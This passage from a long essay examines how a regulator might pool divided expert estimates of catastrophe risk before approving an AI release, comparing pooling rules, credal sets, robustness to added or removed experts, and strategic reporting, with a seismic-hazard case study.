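Philosophers and statisticians also judge pooling rules by general conditions. One natural condition is that if everyone gives an event the same probability, the pooled estimate should equal that probability. Geometric pooling can violate this condition when the event can happen in several ways.

Suppose two assessors each put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 8,000, which is above the limit. One attributes 90% of the risk to a biological attack and 10% to loss of control, and the other does the reverse. If the regulator pools their overall estimates, the result is 1 in 8,000. If the regulator instead uses geometric pooling for each kind of catastrophe separately and adds the results, the total is about 1 in 13,300, which is within the limit. The regulator would then allow a release that both assessors would refuse. In a milder example from Elkin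 and Pettigrew, two people agree on a 50% chance of no rain, but the pooled figure becomes 52% once the question distinguishes light rain from heavy rain.

Linear pooling preserves any probability that all members share. Ideally, it would also give the same result whether members update on new evidence before pooling or pool first and then update the pooled estimate. With fixed weights, the two results generally differ.

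Elkin and Pettigrew do not think this is a serious fault, because the weights arguably ought to change. If one racing expert thought a horse had probably won yesterday and another thought it had probably lost, learning that it won gives the first expert a better record. Pooling before updating gives the same result as updating before pooling if each member's new weight is proportional to their old weight multiplied by the probability they gave to the evidence.

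No rule for pooling estimates into one number can have all of the following properties unless it puts all the weight on one member. If a rule keeps any probability that all members share, and calculates an event's probability only from the members' probabilities for that event, it must be a weighted average when there are at least three possible outcomes. The only weighted averages that always give the same answer whether members update on evidence before or after pooling are those that use a single member's estimates.

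### The case for keeping a set

Stewart and Ojea Quintana argue for keeping estimates as a set, using Isaac Levi's distinction between consensus at the start of an inquiry and consensus at its end. When people who disagree begin to investigate something together, they can keep the beliefs they share and suspend judgement on the rest. If they adopted one side's belief at the start, they would be assuming what they had set out to discover.

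The next premise extends this to probabilities. The five assessors agree that the risk is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100, but they do not agree on any figure in between. All five would reject the mean of 1 in 500, which A to D think is far too high and E thinks is five times too low. No experiment has established it either. Levi likens such a figure to the outcome of a vote or a bargain. To suspend judgement among the estimates, the regulator must keep each one available for calculating the expected results of a decision, and the estimates then form a credal set.

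The most questionable premise is that the regulator is looking for common ground. Someone outside the panel may instead want to use the experts' opinions as evidence. Stewart and Ojea Quintana treat this as a separate task, in which the outsider revises their beliefs based on what the experts say and how well informed each one is. They also concede that a group may compromise on a single number so that it can act.

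Another argument for sets is that a pooled number hides how far the experts disagree. If two equally competent medical experts put the probability that a treatment reduces symptoms at 0.3 and 0.9, their average is 0.6. A policymaker who sees only the average would conclude that the evidence favours the treatment, and would not learn that one expert expects it to fail. The average would also be 0.6 if the experts had said 0.55 and 0.65, so the policymaker could not tell the two cases apart. A policymaker given both estimates could, and could still calculate the average.

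Robert Nau objected that a set formed by collecting opinions can only grow as more experts join, though one would expect more opinions to make the answer more precise at least sometimes. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that more parties usually have less in common, and that a group should reduce its uncertainty by gathering evidence, not by averaging. They add that a group might not want to seek consensus with certain people, but call this "a different matter". For a regulator using the worst-case rule, however, the choice of whose opinions to include determines the decision.

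### The bare set and the convex hull

A decision-maker can keep the medical experts' opinions as a set in two ways. The bare union contains only the numbers they gave, 0.3 and 0.9. The convex hull also contains every weighted average of those numbers, so it covers everything from 0.3 to 0.9. For the panel, the bare union has five members, and the convex hull is the whole admissible range.

Levi preferred the hull, which includes every weighted average of the experts' estimates, because each average is a possible way to settle the disagreement, and people who suspend judgement should not rule any of them out. The main argument against the hull is that averaging can make events correlated even when every expert considers them independent.

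Suppose two assessors agree that two safeguards fail independently, but one gives each safeguard a 1 in 10 chance of failing and the other gives each 1 in 1,000. Their chances of both safeguards failing are then 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, which average to about 1 in 200. But their average chance of each safeguard failing is 5.05%, so if the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be only about 1 in 390. The averaged probabilities therefore imply that one failure makes the other more likely, which neither assessor believes. Elkin and Pettigrew show that a group that averages its probabilities but still treats such events as independent can accept a package of bets that loses $52.50 whatever happens.

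Their results for the main conditions are as follows.

| Condition | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Convex hull | Bare union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a probability that all members share | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stays within the members' range | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the same result whether updating or pooling comes first | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps events independent when all members do | No | No | No | Yes |

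Geometric pooling fails the first two conditions only when there are more than two outcomes. The bare union of the opinions meets every condition, mainly because it leaves them unchanged. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept that this is, in a sense, not aggregating at all, but they see no reason why a group's opinion must be an average.

The worst-case rule gives the same result for the hull and the bare union, because both have the same highest and lowest members. The choice between them can matter under E-admissibility, which requires an option to be best under at least one distribution in the set. Suppose approving the treatment is worth 10 if it works, rejecting it is worth 10 if it fails, either mistake is worth nothing, and a limited trial is worth 6 whether or not the treatment works. Rejection is best if the probability that the treatment works is 0.3, and approval is best if it is 0.9.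 The trial is best only for probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, so it is E-admissible with the hull but not with the bare union. A regulator considering a restricted release could face the same problem.

### The case for pooling

A regulator needs to rank its options in order to act. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes a unanimity rule under which one option is better than another only if every expert ranks it higher. The rule gives no ranking on this panel because E disagrees with the others, and such disagreement is more common when the set of estimates is wider. The worst-case rule always gives a ranking, but here that ranking depends on E alone.

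A set also gives a poorly supported opinion the same standing as a well-supported one. The range would be equally wide whether E had spent a year modelling the system or had guessed. Elkin and Pettigrew, who credit sets with many advantages, consider both the hull and the bare union too inclusive in such cases. They imagine an expert with radically unsupported views whose extreme estimate widens the group's range to between 1% and 99%. A linear pool could give this expert little weight, but an ordinary credal set has no weights to reduce. Some researchers have proposed ways to add weights, though Elkin and Pettigrew think the best solution is far from certain.

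Another reason to average estimates is accuracy. Suppose three people guess that a marrow weighs 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, and it weighs 91. Their squared errors average about 31, but the squared error of their mean guess is about 22. Whenever people disagree, the squared error of their mean guess is smaller than the average of their individual squared errors, and no other pooling rule guarantees this.

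The guarantee is of little use for very small probabilities. If the true risk of the release were 1 in 100,000, the panel's mean would still have a lower squared error, on average, than a randomly chosen assessor's estimate, because the assessor chosen might be E. But the mean would be 200 times too high, and the regulator would refuse a release well within the limit. Sets have a different problem with accuracy, which is that there is no fully satisfactory way to score a set of probabilities against what happens. A regulator therefore cannot yet check a credal set's record as it would a forecaster's.

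Linear pooling also preserves agreement about what to do. If all members value the outcomes alike and each expects refusal to do better than release, refusal will also have the higher expected value under a linear pool. No other single-number rule guarantees this, and the example of the two assessors at 1 in 8,000 shows how geometric pooling can fail. The hull and the bare union offer corresponding guarantees, so this argument favours linear pooling over other averages but not over sets.

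Pooling members' probabilities doesn't guarantee that a group will choose what every member prefers if their values also differ. In one of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples, two friends both want to see a film called *Ocean*. One wants a nature documentary and thinks the film is probably one, while the other wants a heist film and thinks it is probably one of those. Once they average their probabilities, each kind of film is equally likely, and by either friend's values they should stay at home. A regulator can avoid this problem by asking assessors only for probabilities and setting the tolerance limit separately.

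### A set of allowed weights

Crès and colleagues found a family of rules that includes both linear pooling and the convex hull. The decision-maker chooses a set of allowed weightings, written Λ, and calculates a linear pool for each one. If the experts hold the distributions *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the decision-maker's credal set is

*C* = {λ₁*p*₁ + … + λₙ*p*ₙ : (λ₁, …, λₙ) is in Λ}.

If the set of weightings Λ contains only one weighting, the result is an ordinary linear pool. If Λ contains every possible weighting, including those that give one expert all the weight, the result is the full convex hull of the experts' estimates. With a set between these extremes, the decision-maker can take account of the number and quality of experts behind each estimate without choosing exact weights.

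The range can then reflect how many experts hold each view. In the earlier example of nine experts at 0.4 and one at 0.1, the range is 0.355 to 0.385 if each expert's weight must lie between 5% and 15%. With nine experts at 0.1 and one at 0.4, it is 0.115 to 0.145.

The theorem shows when a decision-maker must use a rule of this kind. It assumes that the experts and the decision-maker value outcomes alike, and that each judges an option by its lowest expected value across their own set of probabilities, which for an expert may be a single distribution. Crès and colleagues add a condition called Expert Uncertainty Aversion. Under this condition, if every expert values an option at least as highly as a given weighted average of their values for some other options, the decision-maker must do the same with their own values. The condition holds exactly when some closed and convex set Λ produces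 the decision-maker's values. The decision-maker can compute these values without the experts' probabilities, by applying each weighting in Λ to the experts' final valuations and taking the lowest result.

The condition is stronger than ordinary unanimity, which requires only that the decision-maker prefer one option to another if every expert does. Crès and colleagues wanted a stronger condition because unanimity allows a decision-maker to form a definite belief from the views of uncertain experts. Suppose one expert thinks the first of two states is at least as likely as the second, and another thinks the opposite. The only probability both allow is exactly 50%, and the decision-maker could keep that probability alone without violating unanimity. Crès and colleagues call this "an optimistic mix of the pessimistic views".

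Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, showed that ordinary unanimity is enough if the decision-maker wants a general rule. Crès and colleagues had considered one fixed group of opinions, whereas Hill asked for a rule that works for any opinions the experts might have. Hill also required that the decision-maker's value for an option depend only on the experts' values for that option. With at least three possible states of the world, every rule that meets these requirements and respects unanimity uses a fixed set of allowed weightings, and each rule has only one such set.

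The theorem requires three states, so it does not apply when a regulator asks only whether there will be a catastrophe. With two states, the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates also satisfies Hill's conditions, although no fixed set of weightings produces it for three or more experts. The panel's midpoint is about 1 in 200. If the regulator distinguished misuse from loss of control, there would be a third state and the theorem would apply.

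### Choosing the weights decides who counts

Neither theorem determines which weightings to allow. The table applies several choices to the panel and then uses the worst-case rule.

| Allowed weightings | Range of pooled estimates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights only | about 1 in 500 | Refuse |
| Every possible weighting | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 | Refuse |
| Each assessor between 10% and 30% | about 1 in 990 to 1 in 330 | Refuse |
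| E at most 0.5%, others unrestricted | 1 in 1,000,000 to just under 1 in 10,000 | Accept |
| E at zero, others unrestricted | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 20,000 | Accept |

Setting E's weight to zero is the same as leaving E off the panel. Capping it at 0.5% leads to the same verdict, though the regulator could truthfully say that E's estimate had counted. But if every allowed weighting gives E at least 1%, all the pooled estimates exceed the limit, and even a regulator who used the lowest one would refuse release. Allowing each panel member a weight of 10% to 30%, which seems moderate, therefore produces a robust verdict against release from a divided panel.

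A regulator could defend a cap on E's weight by treating each expert's weight as the probability that the expert is right. A cap of 0.5% would then require the regulator to be at least 99.5% sure that E is wrong. That is a strong claim about an expert the regulator chose to consult, and it would need support, perhaps from E's forecasting record or from faults in E's model.

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the regulator has such support. Crès and colleagues note that Λ can reflect both what the decision-maker knows about the experts' reliability and how much the decision-maker dislikes uncertainty. Two regulators with the same information about E could therefore choose different caps and reach opposite verdicts. An outsider would need to know the regulators' reasons as well as their weights to judge whether either had treated E's estimate fairly.

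## How much one added or removed estimate can change the verdict

Interested parties can rarely set the assessors' weights, but they can propose another expert or object to one already on the panel. The rule that turns estimates into a decision determines how much adding or removing one expert changes the verdict.

### Why additions can only widen the range

Let *S* be the set of admitted estimates and *t* the tolerance limit. The worst-case rule accepts a release exactly when max *S* ≤ *t*. If someone adds estimates, the new set *S*′ still contains every member of *S*, so max *S*′ ≥ max *S* and min *S*′ ≤ min *S*. The admissible range therefore widens or stays the same. Removing estimates narrows the range or leaves it unchanged.

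If the regulator has refused a release, then max *S* > *t*. Adding an estimate can't lower the maximum, so max *S*′ > *t* too, and the refusal stands. Even if a developer brought in a thousand experts who put the risk at zero, E's 1 in 100 would still be the highest estimate. An addition can turn acceptance into refusal, though, as adding E to a panel of A to D does. Removing an estimate can turn refusal into acceptance, as dropping E does, but it can't turn acceptance into refusal, because if every estimate is within the limit, so is every estimate in a smaller set.

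The proof applies to the full range from the lowest estimate to the highest. It does not apply to the narrower ranges that Crès and colleagues build from weighted averages, because adding an assessor takes weight from the existing ones. If each assessor's weight must lie between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share, adding a sixth assessor whose estimate is zero would lower the top of the panel's range from about 1 in 330 to about 1 in 400.

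### When a ban needs every estimate

Now suppose the regulator bears the burden of proof and may ban a release only if every admissible estimate exceeds the limit (min *S* > *t*). The members of a second hypothetical panel, who assessed a different system, are far more worried.

| Assessor | Probability of catastrophe | Compared with the limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| F | 1 in 5,000 | 2 times higher |
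| G | 1 in 2,000 | 5 times higher |
| H | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times higher |
| I | 1 in 500 | 20 times higher |
| J | 1 in 100 | 100 times higher |

All five estimates exceed the limit, so the regulator can ban the release. If the developer finds one expert who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000,000 and gets that estimate admitted, the ban fails, although five of the six assessors still think the system is too dangerous. Under the worst-case rule, adding that expert would have made no difference, and the developer would have had to remove all five original assessors to avoid the ban.

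The burden of proof therefore decides what each side will ask for.

| Who bears the burden of proof | A party that wants release gains by | A party that wants refusal gains by |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (one high estimate blocks release) | excluding high estimates | adding a high estimate |
| Regulator (one low estimate blocks a ban) | adding a low estimate | excluding low estimates |

Under the worst-case rule, a company has reason to demand strict standards for admitting experts, but if a ban needs unanimity, it has reason to demand a wide range of views. Neither demand is good evidence of what the company believes about expertise.

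### How many additions reverse each rule

Adding estimates under a pooling rule can change the verdict in either direction, but the number needed varies widely. The table starts from the original panel of A to E.

| Rule | Verdict on A to E | Additions that reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | Refuse | No number is enough |
| Mean | Refuse | 96 estimates of zero |
| Geometric pooling | Accept | One estimate of 1 in 100 or higher |
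| Mean after dropping the highest and lowest | Accept | One estimate above 1 in 3,125 |
| Median | Accept | Three estimates above about 1 in 6,700 |

The five estimates add up to 0.010081. Adding a zero leaves that sum unchanged but increases the number of estimates it is divided by. The mean falls within the limit once there are 101 estimates, so the developer would need to add 96 zeros. If each added estimate were 1 in 1,000,000 instead of zero, the developer would need 97 of them. If E's estimate had been 1 in 2, the developer would need 4,996 zeros.

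Changing the verdict from acceptance to refusal is much easier. The mean of A to D is about 1 in 49,000, and one new estimate above about 1 in 2,400 pushes it over the limit. Because the limit is so close to zero, an estimate can be much further above it than below it, so the mean behaves almost like the worst-case rule.

Geometric pooling treats high and low estimates more evenly, because it works with orders of magnitude. Adding one estimate of 1 in 2 raises the pooled figure from about 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 4,600. Adding an estimate of 1 in 100 instead raises it to about 1 in 9,970, which is just over the limit. If someone has added the 1 in 2, another estimate slightly below 1 in 1,000,000 brings the figure back within the limit, so two determined parties could keep reversing the verdict by adding estimates.

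The median needs three additions because D's estimate is still the middle one after two. A third brings the total to eight, so the median becomes the average of D's estimate and a high one, which exceeds the limit. If the regulator always took the lower of the two middle estimates instead, it would take four additions to exceed the limit.

### The zero veto

In geometric pooling, an assessor who gives catastrophe a probability of zero forces the pooled probability to zero, and the regulator cannot weaken this veto by reducing the assessor's weight. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so a weight of 1% has the same effect as a weight of 50%. An assessor who is certain of catastrophe forces the pooled probability to one, because the probability of safety becomes zero. If the panel includes both assessors, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

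*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* excludes exact zeros, but very small estimates can have nearly the same effect. On the second panel, where every assessor would refuse the release, adding one estimate of 1 in 3 billion brings the geometric pool within the limit. A regulator could count anything below 1 in 1,000,000 as 1 in 1,000,000. The developer would then need three experts with estimates that low instead of one, and the regulator would have to explain why nobody can know that a risk is smaller than 1 in 1,000,000.

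### Breakdown points

Statisticians have a standard measure of how much bad data a method can withstand, called the breakdown point. In the version by Donoho and Huber (1983), which *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) sets out, an adversary adds arbitrary values to a sample of good ones. The breakdown point is the smallest share of added values that lets the adversary push the result beyond any bound. This version suits the problem well because someone who stacks a panel is also adding arbitrary values.

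Adding one bad value to five good ones can move their mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/6. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) calls this the worst possible result for an estimator. The median's breakdown point is 1/2, because the median stays within the range of the good values as long as they outnumber the bad ones.

Another version of the measure lets the adversary corrupt existing values instead of adding new ones. A median of five values survives two corrupted values but not three. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) therefore gives its breakdown point as 2/5, the largest fraction it survives. Under a different convention the figure is 3/5, the smallest fraction that destroys it. A regulator who quotes a breakdown point has to state the convention used.

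These definitions also need adjusting for probabilities, because a mean probability cannot go to infinity and a regulator cares about whether the result crosses the limit. The natural replacement is the smallest share of added estimates that reverses the verdict. For the median on A to E this is 3/8 rather than 1/2, because E was already above the limit. For the mean it is 96/101 if the regulator starts with A to E and has refused, but only 1/5 if the regulator starts with A to D and has accepted, so each direction needs its own number. *Test Resistance* (Ylvisaker, 1977) likewise defines resistance to acceptance and resistance to rejection separately for hypothesis tests.

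### Why a median gives no reason to exaggerate

So far the existing assessors have reported what they believe, but they might instead shade their numbers to pull the result towards their own view. Francis Galton raised this problem in 1907 for juries that set damages and committees that settle on a sum of money, according to *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. He objected that an average gives voting power to cranks "in proportion to their crankiness", and he recommended the median because a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low.

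Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed how far this idea extends. A person's preferences are single-peaked if they have one favorite result and, on either side of it, like results less the further away they are. Suppose each assessor wants the panel's published number to be as close as possible to their own estimate. The median is C's 1 in 50,000, so C has no reason to lie. E would like a higher number, but reporting 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 100 leaves the median unchanged. E could move it only by reporting a number below C's, which would lower it. Likewise, A would like a lower number but could only raise the median. Economists call a rule strategy-proof when, as here, every assessor does at least as well by reporting honestly as by lying, whatever the others report.

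The mean does not have this property. If the other four reported honestly, E could bring the panel's mean to exactly 1 in 100 by reporting about 1 in 20.

Moulin's theorem identifies every strategy-proof rule that treats assessors alike and never picks a result that all of them would want to change in the same direction. Each rule takes the median of the *n* reports together with *n* − 1 fixed values. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that people often think of these fixed values as the reports of "phantom voters". With five assessors there are four phantoms. Two at zero and two at one give the ordinary median, while four at one give the highest of the five real estimates. The worst-case rule depends on that highest estimate, so the number it uses comes from the same family of rules as the median. Under the preferences the theorem assumes, groups also cannot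 gain by coordinating false reports.

Under the theorem, assessors have no reason to misstate the number they want the panel to reach, but that number is their honest estimate only if they want the panel to agree with them. An interested party cares about the verdict. Someone paid to prevent the release wants the panel's number to be above 1 in 10,000, whatever they privately believe, and a strategy-proof rule gives them no reason to report a lower one.

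Even so, the median limits what such a person can achieve. With an odd number of assessors, the median exceeds the limit exactly when a majority of the estimates do. Each assessor in effect casts one vote on whether the risk is too high, and reporting 1 in 2 counts for no more than reporting 1 in 9,000. Galton proposed something similar for committees. *Statistical Investigations* describes members raising their hands, instead of naming a sum, to show whether they favoured less than one fixed amount, more than another, or something in between. A regulator who uses the median could likewise ask assessors only whether the risk exceeds the limit. The verdict would still change if two of A to D lied and joined E.

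### Changing the panel instead of the numbers

Moulin's argument takes the list of assessors as given. *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) shows that a participant who can sign up more than once can change the result. If three people want a facility at points 1, 2 and 3 on a line, respectively, the median places it at 2. If the first person adds two false identities and reports 1 three times, the median moves to 1. Risk experts are easier to identify than anonymous internet users, but a company could get much the same result without false names by funding several research groups with the same view.

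Computer scientists call this control, which means changing who takes part in a vote, and distinguish it from manipulation, in which voters misreport their preferences. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began the study of control in 1992 by asking how hard it is to make a candidate win by adding or deleting voters or candidates. *The Shield that Never Was* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) gives everyday examples. A campaign adds voters when it sends vans to drive people to the polls, and deletes them when it spreads rumours that police at the polls will arrest people with outstanding warrants. A referee had asked why electorates with single-peaked preferences should not simply use the median. The paper answers, in part, that the lack of an incentive to lie "does not say anything about a rule's resistance to control".

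Voting theorists call a voting system immune to a kind of control if that control can never achieve its aim, and susceptible if it sometimes can. By these definitions, the worst-case rule is susceptible to adding estimates to secure refusal and to deleting them to secure acceptance. It is immune to adding estimates to secure acceptance and to deleting them to secure refusal. The median is susceptible to all four kinds of control.

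Much of this research looked for voting systems in which a computer would take impractically long to work out how to manipulate the result. Faliszewski and colleagues found that this protection often disappears when preferences are single-peaked. A risk panel never had it, because anyone can sort five estimates and count how many more they need to change the verdict.

Todo and colleagues also worked out which of Moulin's rules resist duplicate reports. All the phantoms must share one value, α, that stays the same however many people report. The result is α if α lies between the lowest and highest reports, and otherwise the report closest to α. When a regulator compares this result with a tolerance limit, only two decision rules are possible. If α is above the limit, the regulator accepts only when every estimate is within the limit, which is the worst-case rule. If α is at or below the limit,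 the regulator refuses only when every estimate exceeds it. The choice of α therefore decides who bears the burden of proof when the panel is divided.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti, in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, study voters who choose a set of items and whose liking for each item does not depend on the others. They report that if nobody can gain by lying or voting more than once, and the rule excludes no set in advance, then each item needs either one voter's support or everyone's.

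Both results occur because a single high estimate is enough for the worst-case rule to refuse. Adding copies of E therefore changes nothing, but the first E can decide the verdict. A rule that requires several high estimates before refusing can withstand a single hostile expert, but it gives a party that can supply several experts a reason to do so.

### Dropping the extremes

Many organisations compromise between the mean and the median by dropping the highest and lowest estimates and averaging the rest. On the original panel, this leaves B, C and D, whose mean is 1 in 37,500, and E no longer has any effect. If a second estimate of 1 in 100 is added, the regulator can drop only one of the two. The mean of the remaining four is about 1 in 400, and the regulator refuses. If it dropped two estimates from each end, it would accept again, until a third high estimate was added.

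There is a theoretical case for dropping the most extreme estimates. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, consider a panel on which up to *k* members are adversaries who know the truth, see everyone else's reports and can work together. The aggregator tries to minimize its worst-case extra loss relative to someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how the honest experts' evidence is related. If the loss is the absolute error and the adversaries are a small enough share of the panel, the best method is to drop the *k* lowest and *k* highest reports and average the rest. The extra loss depends on the adversaries' share of the panel, not their number, so enlarging a panel helps only if the new members are more honest, on average, than the old ones.

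Guo and Kong assume that honest experts are all equally accurate and report only "high" or "low", so none of them can know far more than the others. This excludes the most important possibility in E's case. The regulator would also have to know *k* in advance. When Guo and Kong allow a broader range of evidence and reports, they find that even a small group of adversaries can attack the aggregate effectively.

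An extreme estimate can still change the verdict after the regulator drops it. Suppose B switches from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2. The regulator drops B's new estimate as the highest and A's as the lowest. E's 1 in 100 is no longer the highest, so it now counts, and the mean of C, D and E is about 1 in 300, which reverses the verdict. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) describes the same effect in Libor, a benchmark interest rate calculated from banks' own reports. In its example from a panel of seven banks, the bank with the lowest report copies the highest instead. The calculation drops that report, but a report of 4.03% replaces one of 3.99% among the five that count, and the rate rises by 0.008 percentage points. By the paper's calculations, using the median would have cut such effects by about a third.

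Trimming also doesn't make people honest. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, analysed a game in which each player wants the result to be close to their own ideal point between 0 and 1. Unless the rule drops every report except the median, players whose ideal point is below the final result report 0, and those whose ideal point is above it report 1. For each degree of trimming, they found exactly one result that no group of players could improve on by acting together.

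Their theorem predicts what the panel will report if each assessor wants the published number to match their own estimate. Without trimming, A to D report zero and E reports 1 in 20, so the mean is 1 in 100, which is E's own estimate. If the regulator drops the highest and lowest reports, A to C report zero, D reports about 1 in 6,700, and E reports certainty. The mean of the remaining reports is then D's estimate, 1 in 20,000. Trimming changes whose estimate is published, but the reports are still not honest. If the regulator uses the median, the result is C's estimate, 1 in 50,000.

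Louis and colleagues then ran a laboratory experiment with groups of five. Participants misreported under both the mean and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest reports, though those whose preferred outcomes were extreme exaggerated somewhat less as trimming increased. Only the median made participants noticeably more sincere. The researchers conclude that light trimming may lose more in information than it gains in honesty, and that not trimming may sometimes be better.

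### The price of resistance

Any rule that lets a regulator disregard one dishonest assessor also makes the regulator disregard one honest assessor who is right. The rules above use only the five estimates, which are the same whether E is lying or has found a flaw that the other four missed. If four estimates within the limit guarantee acceptance, the system will be accepted even when only the fifth assessor understands it.

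In an invented example, five assessors act independently. Each has a 20% chance of noticing that a dangerous system is dangerous, and a 2% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one, whether by mistake or on purpose. Anyone who raises an alarm estimates the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100, and everyone else gives an estimate far below the limit.

| Rule | Alarms needed to refuse | Chance of refusing a dangerous system | Chance of refusing a safe system |
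|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | 1 | 67% | 9.6% |
| Mean after dropping the highest and lowest | 2 | 26% | 0.4% |
| Median | 3 | 6% | 0.008% |

The median almost eliminates false alarms, but it lets through about 94% of the dangerous systems. The best rule depends on how common dangerous systems are. Suppose a dangerous system carries a risk of 1 in 100, a safe one carries none, and a catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as a release is good, which matches the limit of 1 in 10,000. If one system in 100 is dangerous, the worst-case rule has the lowest expected loss. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, dropping the highest and lowest estimates is best, and if one in 10,000 is dangerous, the median is best.

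Real alarms would not be independent. An interested party that recruits one expert can often recruit three, so the median is less safe from false alarms than it appears in the table. Honest assessors also tend to read the same test results and miss the same flaws, so a regulator who needs three separate warnings may end up waiting for assessors who cannot see the flaw that E sees.

### Publishing the verdict with and without each estimate

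A regulator can at least let outsiders see how much the verdict depends on one person. Leave-one-out reporting means recalculating the verdict after removing each estimate in turn and publishing the results beside the main verdict. Ylvisaker suggested using resistance figures in a similar way, to supplement a test's usual significance level. The results for the original panel follow.

| Rule | Verdict on all five | Estimates whose removal reverses it |
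|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | Refuse | E |
| Mean | Refuse | E |
| Geometric pooling | Accept | A |
| Mean after dropping the highest and lowest | Accept | None |
| Median | Accept | None |

Under geometric pooling, A's estimate is decisive rather than E's. Removing A's estimate raises the pooled figure to slightly above 1 in 10,000, and the regulator refuses. Someone who checked only unusually high estimates would examine E's reasoning closely but never ask whether A had good grounds for saying 1 in 1,000,000.

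The method has a serious flaw because it tests estimates only one at a time. If a second assessor also says 1 in 100, removing either high estimate leaves the other in place, so under the worst-case rule no single estimate appears to matter. A party could therefore hide its influence by supplying two experts. Publishing the smallest number of removals that would reverse the verdict fixes this. That number is easy to find, because under all five rules removing the highest estimates first lowers the result fastest, and removing the lowest first raises it fastest. For the worst-case rule, it is the number of estimates above the limit.

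Removing admitted estimates also cannot show the effect of estimates the regulator never admitted. A regulator that quietly left E off the panel could publish a full set of leave-one-out results for A to D that all show acceptance. To reveal that choice, the regulator would have to list every estimate it rejected, with its reasons and the verdict that including the estimate would have produced.

Publishing every estimate with its assessor's name lets interested parties see whom to discredit or persuade. The regulator could publish each estimate and its reasoning without names, but in a small field, colleagues would probably recognise who gave the only estimate of 1 in 100.

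## Adding extreme estimates to force a verdict

One extreme estimate can decide a verdict, so anyone with a stake in the outcome has good reason to supply one. But people also give extreme estimates because they believe them, and a regulator who treated every outlier as an attempt to manipulate the verdict would lose the input of assessors who notice what others miss.

### Three explanations for the same number

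Assessor E's estimate of 1 in 100 could have reached the regulator in three ways. E may be a sincere outlier who studied the system and believes the figure. E may be exaggerating, believing the risk is 1 in 20,000 but reporting 1 in 100 to block the release. Or E may be a sincere expert recruited by an interested party. For instance, a competitor of the developer may have looked for someone with this view, paid for the research and proposed E for the panel.

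Comparing what a person reports in different settings can reveal exaggeration. The risk of a release doesn't depend on the regulator's limit, so a sincere estimate shouldn't change just because the limit does. If an assessor said 1 in 900 when the limit was 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 9,000 after the regulator lowered it to 1 in 10,000, the assessor is probably choosing estimates that just exceed the limit. Private messages and earlier publications can also contradict an estimate given in public. A sincere expert should be able to explain how they reached the estimate, name evidence that would lower it, and lower it when that evidence turns up. These checks aren't conclusive, because a careful exaggerator can build a model that produces the desired number, and honest people also change their minds.

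These checks don't detect recruitment, because a recruited expert passes all of them. The evidence is how many experts the recruiter approached, what it did with those who gave unwelcome answers, and whether its contracts let it block publication. Suppose one expert in 20 would put the risk at 1 in 100 or higher. A regulator who picks one expert at random has a 5% chance of getting such an estimate. A party that asks 45 experts has a 90% chance of getting at least one, and it need not mention the other experts it asked.

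If the regulator can check E's model, it doesn't matter who found E, because that doesn't affect whether the model is right. But if the regulator can't check the model and treats the panel as a sample of expert opinion, the search has biased that sample.

Recruitment can change a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) models a company that funds researchers whose methods already tend to favour its product. In the model, those researchers publish more, and newcomers copy the methods of successful colleagues. The paper's historical example is a class of heart drugs. Researchers who measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats got encouraging results, but a later trial found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

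### Two studies of the same earthquakes

Officials faced a real outlier in the late 1980s, after two studies of earthquake hazard at American nuclear plants produced very different results. In 1982 the US Geological Survey had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to assess the chance of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. The last great earthquake there had struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886, so the commission had little data and had to rely on experts.

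Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* describes how the commission paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to study all 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. Eleven seismicity experts estimated where earthquakes would occur and how often. Five ground-motion experts supplied attenuation models, which predict how strongly the ground will shake at a given distance from an earthquake. Livermore then paired every seismicity expert with every ground-motion expert, so each ground-motion expert was in 11 of the 55 pairs.

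The commission also recommended that the nuclear industry do its own study, partly for comparison. A consortium of utilities paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to do it, and EPRI covered 56 of the sites using six teams of geoscientists. According to Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, EPRI's own analysts estimated ground motion with a weighted combination of models.

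The National Research Council found that the two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order but that Livermore's hazard figures were consistently higher. The mean estimates differed most, in some cases by orders of magnitude. The industry-funded study had found less danger than the regulator-funded one, as a suspicious outsider would expect if the industry had skewed its results.

### What expert 5 added

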